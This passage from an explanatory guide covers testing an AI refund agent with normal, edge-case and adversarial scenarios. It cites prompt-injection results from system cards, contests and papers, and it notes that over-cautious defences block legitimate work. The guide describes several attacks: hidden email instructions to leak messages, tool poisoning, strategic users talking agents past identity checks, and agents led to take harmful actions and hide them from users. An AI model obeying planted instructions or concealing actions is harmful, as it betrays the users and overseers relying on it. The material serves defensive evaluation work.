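| 8 | $140 | 15 days ago | Clear | Times out after paying |
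| 9 | $140 | 30 days ago | Doesn't say which of two orders | Works |

If the agent asks, the simulated customer says which order they mean or chooses the refund. Every test should then end with exactly one full refund and an accurate email to the customer. If the price is $140, the refund should come only after approval.

All the delivery dates are within the 30-day limit because the agent should refuse a refund at 31 days without calling the refund tool, and any timeout planned for that row would then never happen. The shop should test refusals separately. It should also check the logs to confirm that each planned fault occurred. In 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

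The shop could run all 81 combinations of its four factors, but covering only pairs saves far more tests when there are more factors. Ten factors with three values each make 59,049 combinations, but about 15 tests can cover every pair of values.

Pairwise testing can still miss several kinds of failure:

- **Failures that need three conditions.** The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. For example, none has a $140 refund on the 30th day with a tool that times out without paying. Approval might take most of that day, and by the time the agent tries the payment again it is the 31st day, so it refuses a refund that the customer was owed.
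- **Failures that depend on the order of events.** The table does not specify whether a customer cancels before or after the payment goes through. *TrustBound* (2026), a study of payments started by AI agents, instead checks all 24 orders of four payment events, and all 120 when it adds a cancellation.
- **Failures that happen only sometimes.** If a pair of conditions causes an error in 10% of runs, a single trial has a 90% chance of missing it.
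- **Failures caused by a factor that nobody listed.** The customer who writes twice is an example.

In ordinary software, one or two particular conditions are enough to cause most failures, which is the usual argument for testing conditions in pairs. It is unclear whether this holds for agents, since any detail of the text a model reads could affect what it does.

### When an agent has had enough testing

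Huo and colleagues report that, with no accepted measure of test coverage, developers rely on judgments specific to each project, such as sampling trajectories or grouping similar requests. They also cite evidence that only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar qualities. Several measures are possible, each with a serious weakness:

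| Measure | What a full score requires | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool paths | A run for every sequence of tool calls | Three tools allow 6,561 sequences of eight calls, and a correct sequence can still pay the wrong amount |
| States | A run from every situation, such as "partly refunded" or "awaiting approval" | The tester decides what counts as a separate situation, so broad groups make a full score easy |
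| Policy clauses | A case where each rule applies and one where it does not | It misses situations that the policy does not mention, such as time zones |
| Types of request | A case from every group of similar past emails | It misses new kinds of request |
| Planted faults | At least one failed test whenever someone deliberately damages the agent | Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones |

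Even methods designed to cover rules leave many of them untested. Tuan and Sanyal checked 1,800 generated scenarios against 125 regulatory requirements in finance, insurance and healthcare. Their method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented customer types. Its advantage over simply asking a model for test cases was not statistically significant. A requirement counts as covered if a scenario tests it, whether or not the agent passes.

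The refund agent's policy has only four rules, so those rules are the best place to start. The shop can then plant faults by deleting one rule at a time from the agent's instructions and rerunning the tests. If every test still passes without the 30-day rule, the shop needs more cases near that limit.

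## Adversarial scenarios: testing against people who want the agent to fail

In an adversarial test, the tester looks for the worst result an opponent can cause, not the result a typical customer gets. The tester first has to decide which opponent to test against, because an agent may ignore a sentence that a stranger planted in a web page and still give in to a customer who argues with it for an hour.

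### The threat model

A threat model describes the opponent. It should specify who they are, which channels they control, what they know, how many attempts they get and what counts as harm. A channel is any route by which text reaches the agent, such as user messages, documents and tool results.

The most important distinction is between a malicious user, who attacks the agent by talking to it, and a third party, who uses prompt injection to attack an agent working for someone else. In the second case, the user is usually the victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a real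 flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything.

The shop should consider at least three opponents:

| Opponent | Channels they control | What they want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest customer | Their own emails, and order fields that customers fill in, such as the gift message | A refund that the policy does not allow |
| Outsider | Text that an honest customer forwards, or a courier's note in the order record | Another person's address and purchases |
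| Supplier of a tool | The tool's description and everything it returns | Either of these |

The third opponent may sound far-fetched for a small shop, but companies often connect agents to tools that strangers wrote. The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Some of them were MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to tools. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which the tool itself misleads the agent. (That is a share of the flagged servers, not of all servers.)

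Testers often give the attacker more information than a real one would have. A dishonest customer can't read the refund agent's instructions, but a former employee might remember them, and anyone can learn something from the agent's replies. Giving the attacker the instructions saves time and leaves a margin of safety.

Testers should define harm as something a grader can check, such as a refund above $100 without staff approval. Small changes to this definition can change the result a lot. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human contestant's attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's own task, while the study's automated attacks only had to cause the harm. The same agent would look safer under the contest's rule.

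### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial trials in which the defined harm occurred. If p is the rate for a single attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is the same formula as for pass@k, but here success means that the harm occurred. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Even a 1% success rate can make the attack worth trying. If a success pays $900 and each attempt takes one email, the attacker earns an average of $9 per email.

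In practice, success usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, a security company, in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

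This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the rest. Its success rate is 1% on the first attempt and still 1% after 100 attempts. That would be good for the shop, which could find and fix the weak scenario.

Independence can also fail in the other direction, because an attacker who learns from each reply is more likely to succeed on later attempts. The shop can somewhat limit the number of attempts, k, by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails, although a determined fraudster will open new accounts.

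A published attack success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts were made and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. A company advertising its agent would presumably prefer to publish the first figure.

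### Fixed attack sets, adaptive attackers and human red teams

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that the tester runs unchanged against every version of the agent. It is inexpensive and repeatable, so it makes a good regression test. It should cover several styles of attack, because an agent's results can vary widely between them. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 87 long tasks, with a third party who could plant text in the environment but could not change the user's request. They wrote the planted instructions in six styles, and the attack success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.2% to 59.1% depending on the style. The style that worked best on GPT-5 succeeded less often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (32.6%), but another style succeeded more often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (63.2%) than on GPT-5 (45.0%). A tester who used only one style could therefore have ranked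 either model as safer.

An adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to what the agent does. It is usually another language model, which reads the agent's reply and tool calls before writing its next attempt. A human red team attacks the agent with its owner's permission. People are slower and cost more, but they can invent kinds of attack that nobody has listed.

A fixed set of attacks overstates an agent's safety once developers have trained the model or adjusted the filters until those attacks stop working. A low attack success rate may then show only that the agent resists the attacks in the set, and a real opponent can write new ones.

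In an early demonstration in January 2025, researchers at the US government's AI Safety Institute tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one worked 81% of the time. Running each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, but new attacks still work more often than old ones.

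Testing with more attacks does not necessarily make a test better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither copy had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with up to 19 of 40 tasks hijacked, compared with 11 for the other. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks already known to be weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. They think the tools found a few tricks and reworded them thousands of times. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test was, and the number of different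 techniques would be a better one.

### Public competitions

Companies and governments have also paid the public to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one such contest, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked agents built on 22 models by talking to them and by planting instructions in data the agents would read.

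A later contest dealt only with planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. In most, the attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final message to the user.

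Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. No model resisted every attack, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. More capable models were only slightly more robust. The prize money was $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack.

Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the rates average over all contestants, including beginners, and a few skilled contestants found a disproportionate share of the successful attacks. A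 company that expects a skilled attacker should assume a higher rate.

Gray Swan, which ran the contest, has repeated it several times in 2026 with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays people to find prompt injections in the agent software companies use. The bounty is closer to what the shop needs, since the shop will release a whole agent and not only a model.

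### Recent figures for prompt injection

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 has since replaced, is unusually informative because it includes a fixed attack set and two adaptive attackers of different strengths.

The fixed set has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, taken from Gray Swan's competitions. The adaptive attackers are versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool, which trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked. The first column of figures shows the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, and the others show the share of all attempts that succeeded.

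| Model | Fixed set, within 15 attempts | Earlier adaptive attacker | Stronger adaptive attacker | Stronger attacker, with extra safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Only the attacker changed between the second and third columns of figures, yet Opus 5 went from the best of these three models to the worst. Anthropic stresses that this attacker has advantages that real ones lack, because it practised on the scenarios used in the test and got 200 attempts at each. That is a fair point about the 90.93%, but it doesn't make the 2.68% more reliable, because that figure came from an attacker with the same advantages and less training.

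The fixed set probably flatters Fable 5.1. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in front of them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that nobody designed any of the 1,804 attacks to work on Fable 5.1. The results also depend on which attacks are in the set. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September the report covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. (The September tests also passed some requests to an older model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

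In the stronger coding test, a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests redirected about 64% of requests from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filter determined which requests reached it, and those may have been easier to resist. Customers get both models, so 56.87% is the relevant figure for the combination without extra safeguards.

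Those extra safeguards inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. They cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. In a separate web-browsing test, a fuller set of safeguards stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, but these were fixed attacks that red teamers had developed against an older model.

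Robustness also depends on what the agent does. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a coding test, but in a test where it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in coding, and attacks on its screen-based work succeeded only 0.07% of the time. On the fixed set, it had no failures in tool use, the category closest to the refund agent's work. That might reassure the shop somewhat, but it would still need to test its own tools and policy.

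Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in material the agent reads. Indirect injection therefore worked about one time in 35. Without details of the attacker and the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether that is better or worse than Anthropic's results.

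### VERA: 1,600 test cases in three settings

Writing adversarial cases by hand takes a long time, and the cases go out of date as agents gain new tools. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, built a system called VERA that produces and runs them automatically. Each case has three parts:

- **A goal**, which is the specific harm that the attacker is trying to cause.
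- **A starting state**, which a script sets up in the same way before every run.
- **A verifier**, which is a program that checks whether the harm really occurred.

For the refund agent, the goal might be a refund above $100 without approval. The starting state would be a $140 order and a staff mailbox with no approval in it, and the verifier would check for any refund above $100 that staff had not already approved.

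To produce the cases, a language model went through about 800 research papers and sorted what it found into 124 kinds of harm, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment. VERA then formed goals by combining one item from each list. Removing duplicates and impossible combinations left 39,078 goals, and 1,600 of those became working test cases. Language models also wrote the starting states and the verifiers.

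Every case runs in three settings. In the *benign* setting, the agent gets a legitimate task and nobody attacks it. In the *single-channel* setting, the attacker writes the user's messages, but the tools return genuine results. In the *multi-channel* setting, the attacker writes the user's messages and can also alter some tool results. The attacker is a language model that can send up to ten messages per run. It starts with an ordinary request, reads the agent's replies and tool calls, and tries another approach if the agent refuses.

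The verifier checks the final state of the environment first, then the log of tool calls. It relies on the agent's words only when the words themselves are the harm, as when the agent reveals a password.

Feng and colleagues tested four agent programs that people already use for real work, running them in sandboxes:

| Agent | Benign: task completed | Single-channel: attack succeeded | Multi-channel: attack succeeded |
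| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 80.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Codex | 69.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Hermes | 74.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Average | 70.5% | 90.6% | 93.9% |

Persistent attackers nearly always succeeded, and they needed little more than control of the conversation. Being able to alter tool results raised their success rate by only 3.3 percentage points on average. This should worry the shop, because anyone can write to its refund agent.

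The benign column shows the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed, not the share of runs in which they did harm without being attacked. The 20-point gap between the benign and single-channel averages therefore doesn't measure how much the adaptive attacker contributes, although the paper treats it that way. An agent passes a benign case only if it gets every part of the task right, while an attack succeeds if one harmful thing happens. A useful comparison would be the harm verifier's results on the benign cases, but the paper doesn't report any.

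No setting covers a third party acting alone. The multi-channel attacker always controls the user's messages too, so 93.9% is not a success rate for prompt injection against an honest user. Adding a second channel can't make an attacker weaker in principle, because the attacker could ignore it. The small drop for Claude Code may have occurred because the attacker used the extra channel badly and set off a refusal, as Feng and colleagues suggest, or it may be due to chance.

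VERA's results have other limitations. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2, which newer versions have since replaced, and not every agent could run every model. The paper doesn't break down the results by model, so a difference between two agents may come from their models. It also doesn't report that people checked the verifiers, whose mistakes could push the rates up or down. When the attacking model reports that it has failed, VERA records the attack as failed without running the verifier, so it may miss some harm.

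A 90% success rate is still not reassuring. The format matters more to the shop than the exact figure, and the shop could copy it with a few dozen cases based on its own policy. It should add the setting that VERA lacks, in which the customer is honest but the order record contains a planted instruction.

### Why ordinary task success belongs beside the attack rate

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Testers should therefore report the attack success rate alongside how often the agent completes ordinary tasks when nobody attacks it and how often it completes the user's task during an attack.

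Task completion can fall sharply even when a defence works. PromptGuard, a filter for planted instructions, discards any email or document it flags, including parts the agent needs. Help Net Security reports that under one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attempts than a rival method, PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. PIPETTE instead trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. With no attack, the trained agent completed 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%, so better security does not have to make an agent less useful.

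Attacks can also disrupt the user's work without achieving their goal, which might be enough for a rival who wants to annoy the shop's customers. In the tests by Mou and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored about 76% on the users' own tasks under the weakest style of attack and 41% under another.

For the refund agent, the test set should include honest emails that look suspicious, such as the courier's message with the line asking for a full refund. If a new filter throws that email away, the customer who forwarded it never gets an answer. Suppose instead that the filter lowers the attack success rate from 4% to 1% but sends 15% of honest emails to staff. With 2,000 honest emails a week, staff would have 300 more to answer, and the shop would not know this from the attack success rate alone.

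### What a successful attack proves and a failed search does not

One verified success is enough to prove that the harm is possible for that version of the agent, given the attacker's access and knowledge. The tester should repeat the attack to see how reliably it works, and check whether a real opponent could have the same access. An attack that requires a copy of the agent's instructions is less urgent than one that any customer could send. The tester then adds the attack to the fixed test set, preferably with several variants, so that the developers defend against the technique and not just one wording.

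How often attacks will happen in production depends on how many people try, what they can gain and how quickly the shop notices, so a successful attack in a test does not show how common they will be.

A failed search proves much less. The rule of three for failure-free runs does not apply here, because the attacks are only what one attacker thought of in the time available, not a random sample of what future opponents will try. Shade's earlier version failed to break into Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, despite 200 attempts at each, but the stronger version broke into it in all 40. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, states that its benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, everyone who had tested the model on other benchmarks and found nothing had missed the attacks that work.

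A failed search for weaknesses is informative if the attacker was strong. The tester should therefore report who searched, for how long, through which channels and with what knowledge. Testing the same attacker against an older or deliberately weakened agent also helps. If the attacker can't break that agent either, its failure against the new one is no evidence of safety.

The shop can prevent the worst harms without relying on a search for attacks, by limiting what a successful prompt injection can achieve. Schneier on Security argues that preventing injection altogether is impossible in the general case. But if the refund tool rejected any payment that took an order's total refunds above $100 unless staff had recorded an approval, no email could get the agent to exceed that limit, and ordinary software tests could check the rule. The red team could then concentrate on harms the tool can't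 detect, such as a $90 refund for a kettle that isn't broken, or a reply that gives a stranger someone else's address.

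## How the three kinds of scenario differ in what they reveal

Each kind of scenario measures something different, so the same version of an agent can pass 99% of its normal scenarios, fail 20% of its edge cases and give in to a patient fraudster in an adversarial test.

### Three quantities for one agent

Let x be a situation the agent might face, such as a particular email about a particular order. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails in that situation, and P(x) the share of expected sessions in which it occurs. A normal test estimates an average over expected use:

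normal failure rate = Σ P(x) f(x)

An edge-case test estimates the failure rate given one rare condition c, such as a refund call that times out. Both sums cover only the situations where c holds:

edge-case failure rate = Σ P(x) f(x) / Σ P(x)

The failure rate after a timeout is the share of timeouts that are followed by a failure, so it is the same whether timeouts happen daily or once a year.

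An adversarial test looks for the worst result an opponent can find within a budget of time, attempts and knowledge. If L(x) is the loss when the agent fails, this is

worst result = the largest f(x) L(x) among the situations the opponent can find

P(x) does not appear in this formula, because the attacker chooses what to send.

An agent's average failure rate under attack can be far from its worst case. In the prompt-injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The second figure is the better guide to what a determined group can achieve with that many tries.

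| | Normal | Edge-case | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of inputs | A sample of expected use | Conditions the tester lists or generates | An opponent's search |
| Question answered | How often will ordinary users get a wrong result? | How often does the agent fail when this condition arises? | What is the worst an opponent can achieve with this budget? |
| Measure | Failure rate weighted by use | Separate failure rate for each condition | Harm achieved, with the number of attempts |
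| Typical defect found | Skipped approval on large refunds | Second refund after a timeout | Another customer's address sent to a stranger |
| Typical false comfort | A good average hides a rare condition that always causes failure | The condition that matters is not on the list | The attacker was weak |

### Why one score misleads

Suppose the shop's test set has 800 normal cases, 100 edge cases and 100 attacks, and the agent passes 99%, 80% and 95% of them. The pooled pass rate is 96.7%. If the tester adds 400 more edge cases and the agent passes 80% of those too, the same agent's pooled rate drops to 91.9%. The score is worse only because the testing is more thorough, and a team could raise it just by adding easy cases.

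Researchers have tried to stop good results from hiding dangerous ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. In *Claw-Eval*, a set of 300 agent tasks, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply each trial's score by a safety factor. A forbidden action sets that factor to zero, so the trial scores zero however well the agent did the rest. This works within a trial, but the benchmark then averages over tasks, so an agent that takes a forbidden action in one of 300 otherwise perfect trials loses only a third of a percentage point.

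If the shop knew how often normal and edge cases occur, it could weight them by frequency. But it would still count a clumsy email and a stolen refund as one failure each, so it makes more sense to add up the losses from the failures.

### What the failures cost

Take a later version of the refund agent that handles 100,000 sessions. All the numbers are invented:

| Kind of session | Sessions | Failure rate | Failures | Loss per failure | Total loss |
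| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 95,000 | 1% | 950 | $5 | $4,750 |
| Edge-case | 4,900 | 20% | 980 | $20 | $19,600 |
| Attack | 100 | 5% | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Edge cases make up about 5% of sessions but 57% of the $34,350 loss. The five successful attacks make up 0.3% of the failures but 29% of the loss.

Now suppose the attackers notice that their emails sometimes work and come back with 2,000 sessions. At the same 5% success rate, they succeed 100 times, and the loss from attacks becomes $200,000. The shop's total loss is now more than six times what it was, but its overall failure rate rises only from 1.94% to 1.99%, a change that someone watching the rate would probably miss.

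The frequency of normal and edge-case sessions doesn't depend much on how well the agent handles them. Payment services don't time out more often because the agent handles timeouts badly. Frequencies can change, as when a courier strike causes a month of late deliveries, but the agent's failures don't cause the strike. The number of attacks, however, depends on how much money they make. In this example, each attack session earns an average of $100, which gives attackers a good reason to try again.

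The success rate can change too, because attackers drop the wordings that fail. If they find a wording that works half the time, 2,000 sessions using it would cost the shop $2 million. Multiplying the current number of attacks by the current success rate therefore gives the cost of past attacks but is a poor guide to the cost of future ones.

### One defect in three tests

The refund agent may discuss an order only with someone writing from the email address on that order. Suppose it checks the sender's address but also accepts the registered address typed into the message as proof of identity. Normal, edge-case and adversarial tests would each reveal something different about this defect.

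**Normal scenarios.** In the shop's records, 6% of emails come from an address that is not on the order. Most of those senders write again from the registered address when the agent asks. If one in 20 of them just types the registered address in a reply, that is 3 emails in 1,000, and a random set of 300 emails has a 41% chance of containing none. Even if the set includes one, the sender is probably the real customer and the money goes back to the original card, so a grader that checks only the refund records will pass the run. The test report would show about the same success rate as before, with at most one or two privacy violations.

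**Edge cases.** A tester who goes through the policy rule by rule may well write a case about a customer who has lost access to an old email account. If the agent gives in 60% of the time, five trials have a 99% chance of exposing the defect. The report would list a failure rate of around 60% for customers who can't use their registered address. That describes the condition precisely but might understate the danger, because the customer in the case is honest.

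In an adversarial scenario, a red teamer who has a customer's email address and order number asks for the delivery address. The agent refuses, the red teamer types the registered email address, and the agent answers. The red teamer might find this defect in a few minutes, and would report that a stranger can get a customer's home address in two messages. But finding it depends on how the shop has defined harm. A red team looking only for ways to steal money might miss it, since refunds go back to the original card.

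Edge-case tests are the quickest and cheapest, provided somebody thinks of the case. A red team can find a case nobody thought of, but only if it is looking for the right harm.

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They added a rule to τ-bench's shop tasks requiring the agent to authenticate a customer before any sensitive action. They then used GPT-4o to simulate two kinds of user with the same agents. One simply made the request, while the other had a plan, based on the shop's policy, for which false claims to make and which facts to leave out. They ran each of the 30 cases four times.

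DeepSeek-V3 never broke the rule in 120 runs with the ordinary user. By the rule of three, this suggests a true failure rate below 2.5% with such users, or below about 10% if the four runs of each case count as one. These bounds don't apply to strategic users. With the strategic user, the model broke the rule in 16.7% of runs, and in a third of the cases it did so at least once in four runs.

GPT-4o also never broke the rule with the ordinary user, and it did so with the strategic user in only 2.5% of runs. Testing with the ordinary user alone would have shown no difference between the two agents. It would have caught Qwen2.5-70B, which broke the rule in 18.3% of runs even with that user. All these models are long out of date.

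Newer models have the same weakness. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, tested six models as a shop's agent, with attackers who wanted something the agent's policy explicitly forbade. Attackers with no prepared strategy made the agents fail 12% to 29% of the time, depending on the model. Attackers with a plausible story and a series of fallback tactics raised this to between 28% and 48%. (A failure here includes refusing the attack but then not completing a legitimate alternative that the user accepts, so these are not pure attack success rates.)

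The same study also tested conversations in which the user made a normal request unrelated to the attack, such as registering a person to pick up an order, before attacking. The average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Longer conversations don't seem to explain the increase, because in two models the researchers checked, spreading an attack over a similar number of messages had a much smaller effect. A tester who always runs normal requests and attacks in separate sessions would miss this increase.

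### Does a good result on one kind predict a good result on another?

The evidence suggests that an agent's performance on normal scenarios is only weakly related to its performance on edge-case and adversarial ones, so the shop probably can't skip much of the other testing when an agent does well on normal scenarios.

The broadest study of edge cases is by Rabanser and colleagues. They used the corrected τ-bench airline tasks and 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, then repeated both sets with three kinds of disturbance: casual rewordings full of typos and abbreviations, changed data formats, and faults in 20% of tool calls. Each robustness score is the success rate with the disturbance divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1.

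Success rates rose much faster than reliability from one model release to the next, especially on the GAIA tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Surprisingly, most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, but their scores varied widely when requests were reworded.

The design of the fault test may explain part of this. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one fault in ten gets past all three retries, so the agent sees an error in roughly 2% of its calls. The high scores therefore show that agents tolerate occasional errors, but not that they can cope with tools that fail often.

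Ye and colleagues ran a harsher test on three models, with errors or delays in up to 60% of tool calls. The share of tasks that an agent passed at least once in three tries hardly changed, but the share it passed all three times (pass^3) fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, going from 70.8% to 56.5%. Without faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher average score than GLM-5-Turbo, 76.6% against 73.8%, but its pass^3 fell nearly twice as far when faults were added.

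The contrast between the two measures is partly due to how they are calculated, because an occasional failure lowers pass^3 much more than pass@3. The difference between Gemini and GLM is better evidence that ordinary performance doesn't predict resilience.

An agent that withstands one kind of disturbance may not withstand another either. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted different parts of what an agent reads on two benchmarks and found that the most damaging kind of corruption depended on the benchmark. So the shop can't assume an agent that handles untidy emails will also handle untidy order records.

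Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against 13 models with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so a strong link is still possible. A science exam is also a poor measure of how well an agent does its ordinary work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* likewise found little or no consistent relationship in an earlier contest.

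The shop tasks of Hashemi Rad and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because each attack has at least one matching legitimate request. For example, an attacker wants a refund issued as a new gift card and sent to a stranger's email address, while an honest customer wants it on a gift card already in the account. In the main score, an agent earns credit for refusing an attack only in proportion to its success on the matching requests.

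The results imply that in scenarios where DeepSeek-V3.2 refused the attack, it completed about 99% of the matching legitimate requests, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.8. But DeepSeek failed to resist 42% of attacks, compared with 28% for Opus.

A defence can also stop more attacks at the expense of legitimate work. When a second model checked each proposed action against the policy, Opus refused 75% of attacks instead of 71%, but its combined score fell from 66% to 64% because it completed fewer legitimate requests. The drop is small, but measuring only the refusal rate would have missed it. Fixed checks written in ordinary code raised the combined score for all six models, by an average of 8.6 points.

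Difficult tests are not a reliable guide to ordinary use either. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) treat stress-testing and estimating how often problems will occur as separate goals. They found that prompts chosen for their difficulty were a poor guide to whether misbehaviour rates would rise or fall.

If an honest customer can make the agent fail by accident, an attacker who can recreate the conditions can make it fail on purpose. Suppose an edge-case test shows that the agent pays twice when a customer sends two emails at once. A fraudster can send two emails at once every time. An attacker can therefore do at least as much damage as the edge-case tests reveal, if they can recreate the conditions, and an agent that passes those tests may still fail under attack. The shop should give its red team the list of edge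 cases that the agent fails.

### When each kind deserves more weight

Normal scenarios deserve the most weight when the users are trusted, mistakes are easy to reverse and a person checks the work. If the shop's agent only drafted replies for staff to send, the average quality of the drafts would matter most. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. They add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable working on its own.

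Edge cases matter more when an agent works unattended and its actions are hard to undo. An agent that maintains a database overnight may face no attackers, but one mishandled credential error could do more damage than many badly worded messages, as PocketOS found. For such actions, the shop could use the standard from *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests ordinary requests that would cause harm if the agent carried them out without checking. An agent passes a task only if it avoids the harm in all five attempts. Stopping to ask the user also counts as a pass, so a tester should report completed work separately.

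More caution can make an agent less safe. *SentryBench* (2026) covers agents for emergency services, where ignoring a real emergency could kill someone and a false alarm could send responders to the wrong place or alert a whole region. Tests of these agents need to include genuine emergencies as well as attacks, with a separate penalty for each kind of error.

Adversarial scenarios deserve the most weight when strangers can reach the agent and profit from its failures, as they can with the refund agent. In the loss example, attacks cost more than all other failures combined once they exceed about 244 in 100,000 sessions, or roughly one in 400. An online shop that pays out money by email should expect attacks to reach that level if people hear that they work.

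The weights also depend on the agent's tools. If the refund tool itself enforced the $100 limit, a successful attack would cost the shop $100 instead of $2,000, and the 2,000 attack sessions would cost $10,000 in total, about half the loss from edge cases. Attackers would earn an average of $5 per session, so fewer people would bother. The shop could then reasonably spend more of its testing time on timeouts and double refunds.

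## How well test results predict behaviour after release

The shop tests its refund agent because it expects the results to hold once real customers write in. A developer can check this by recording the failure rates it predicts before releasing a new version, then measuring the same failures in live use. OpenAI has done this on a large scale for its chat models, using a method it calls deployment simulation.

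### Replaying old conversations with a new model

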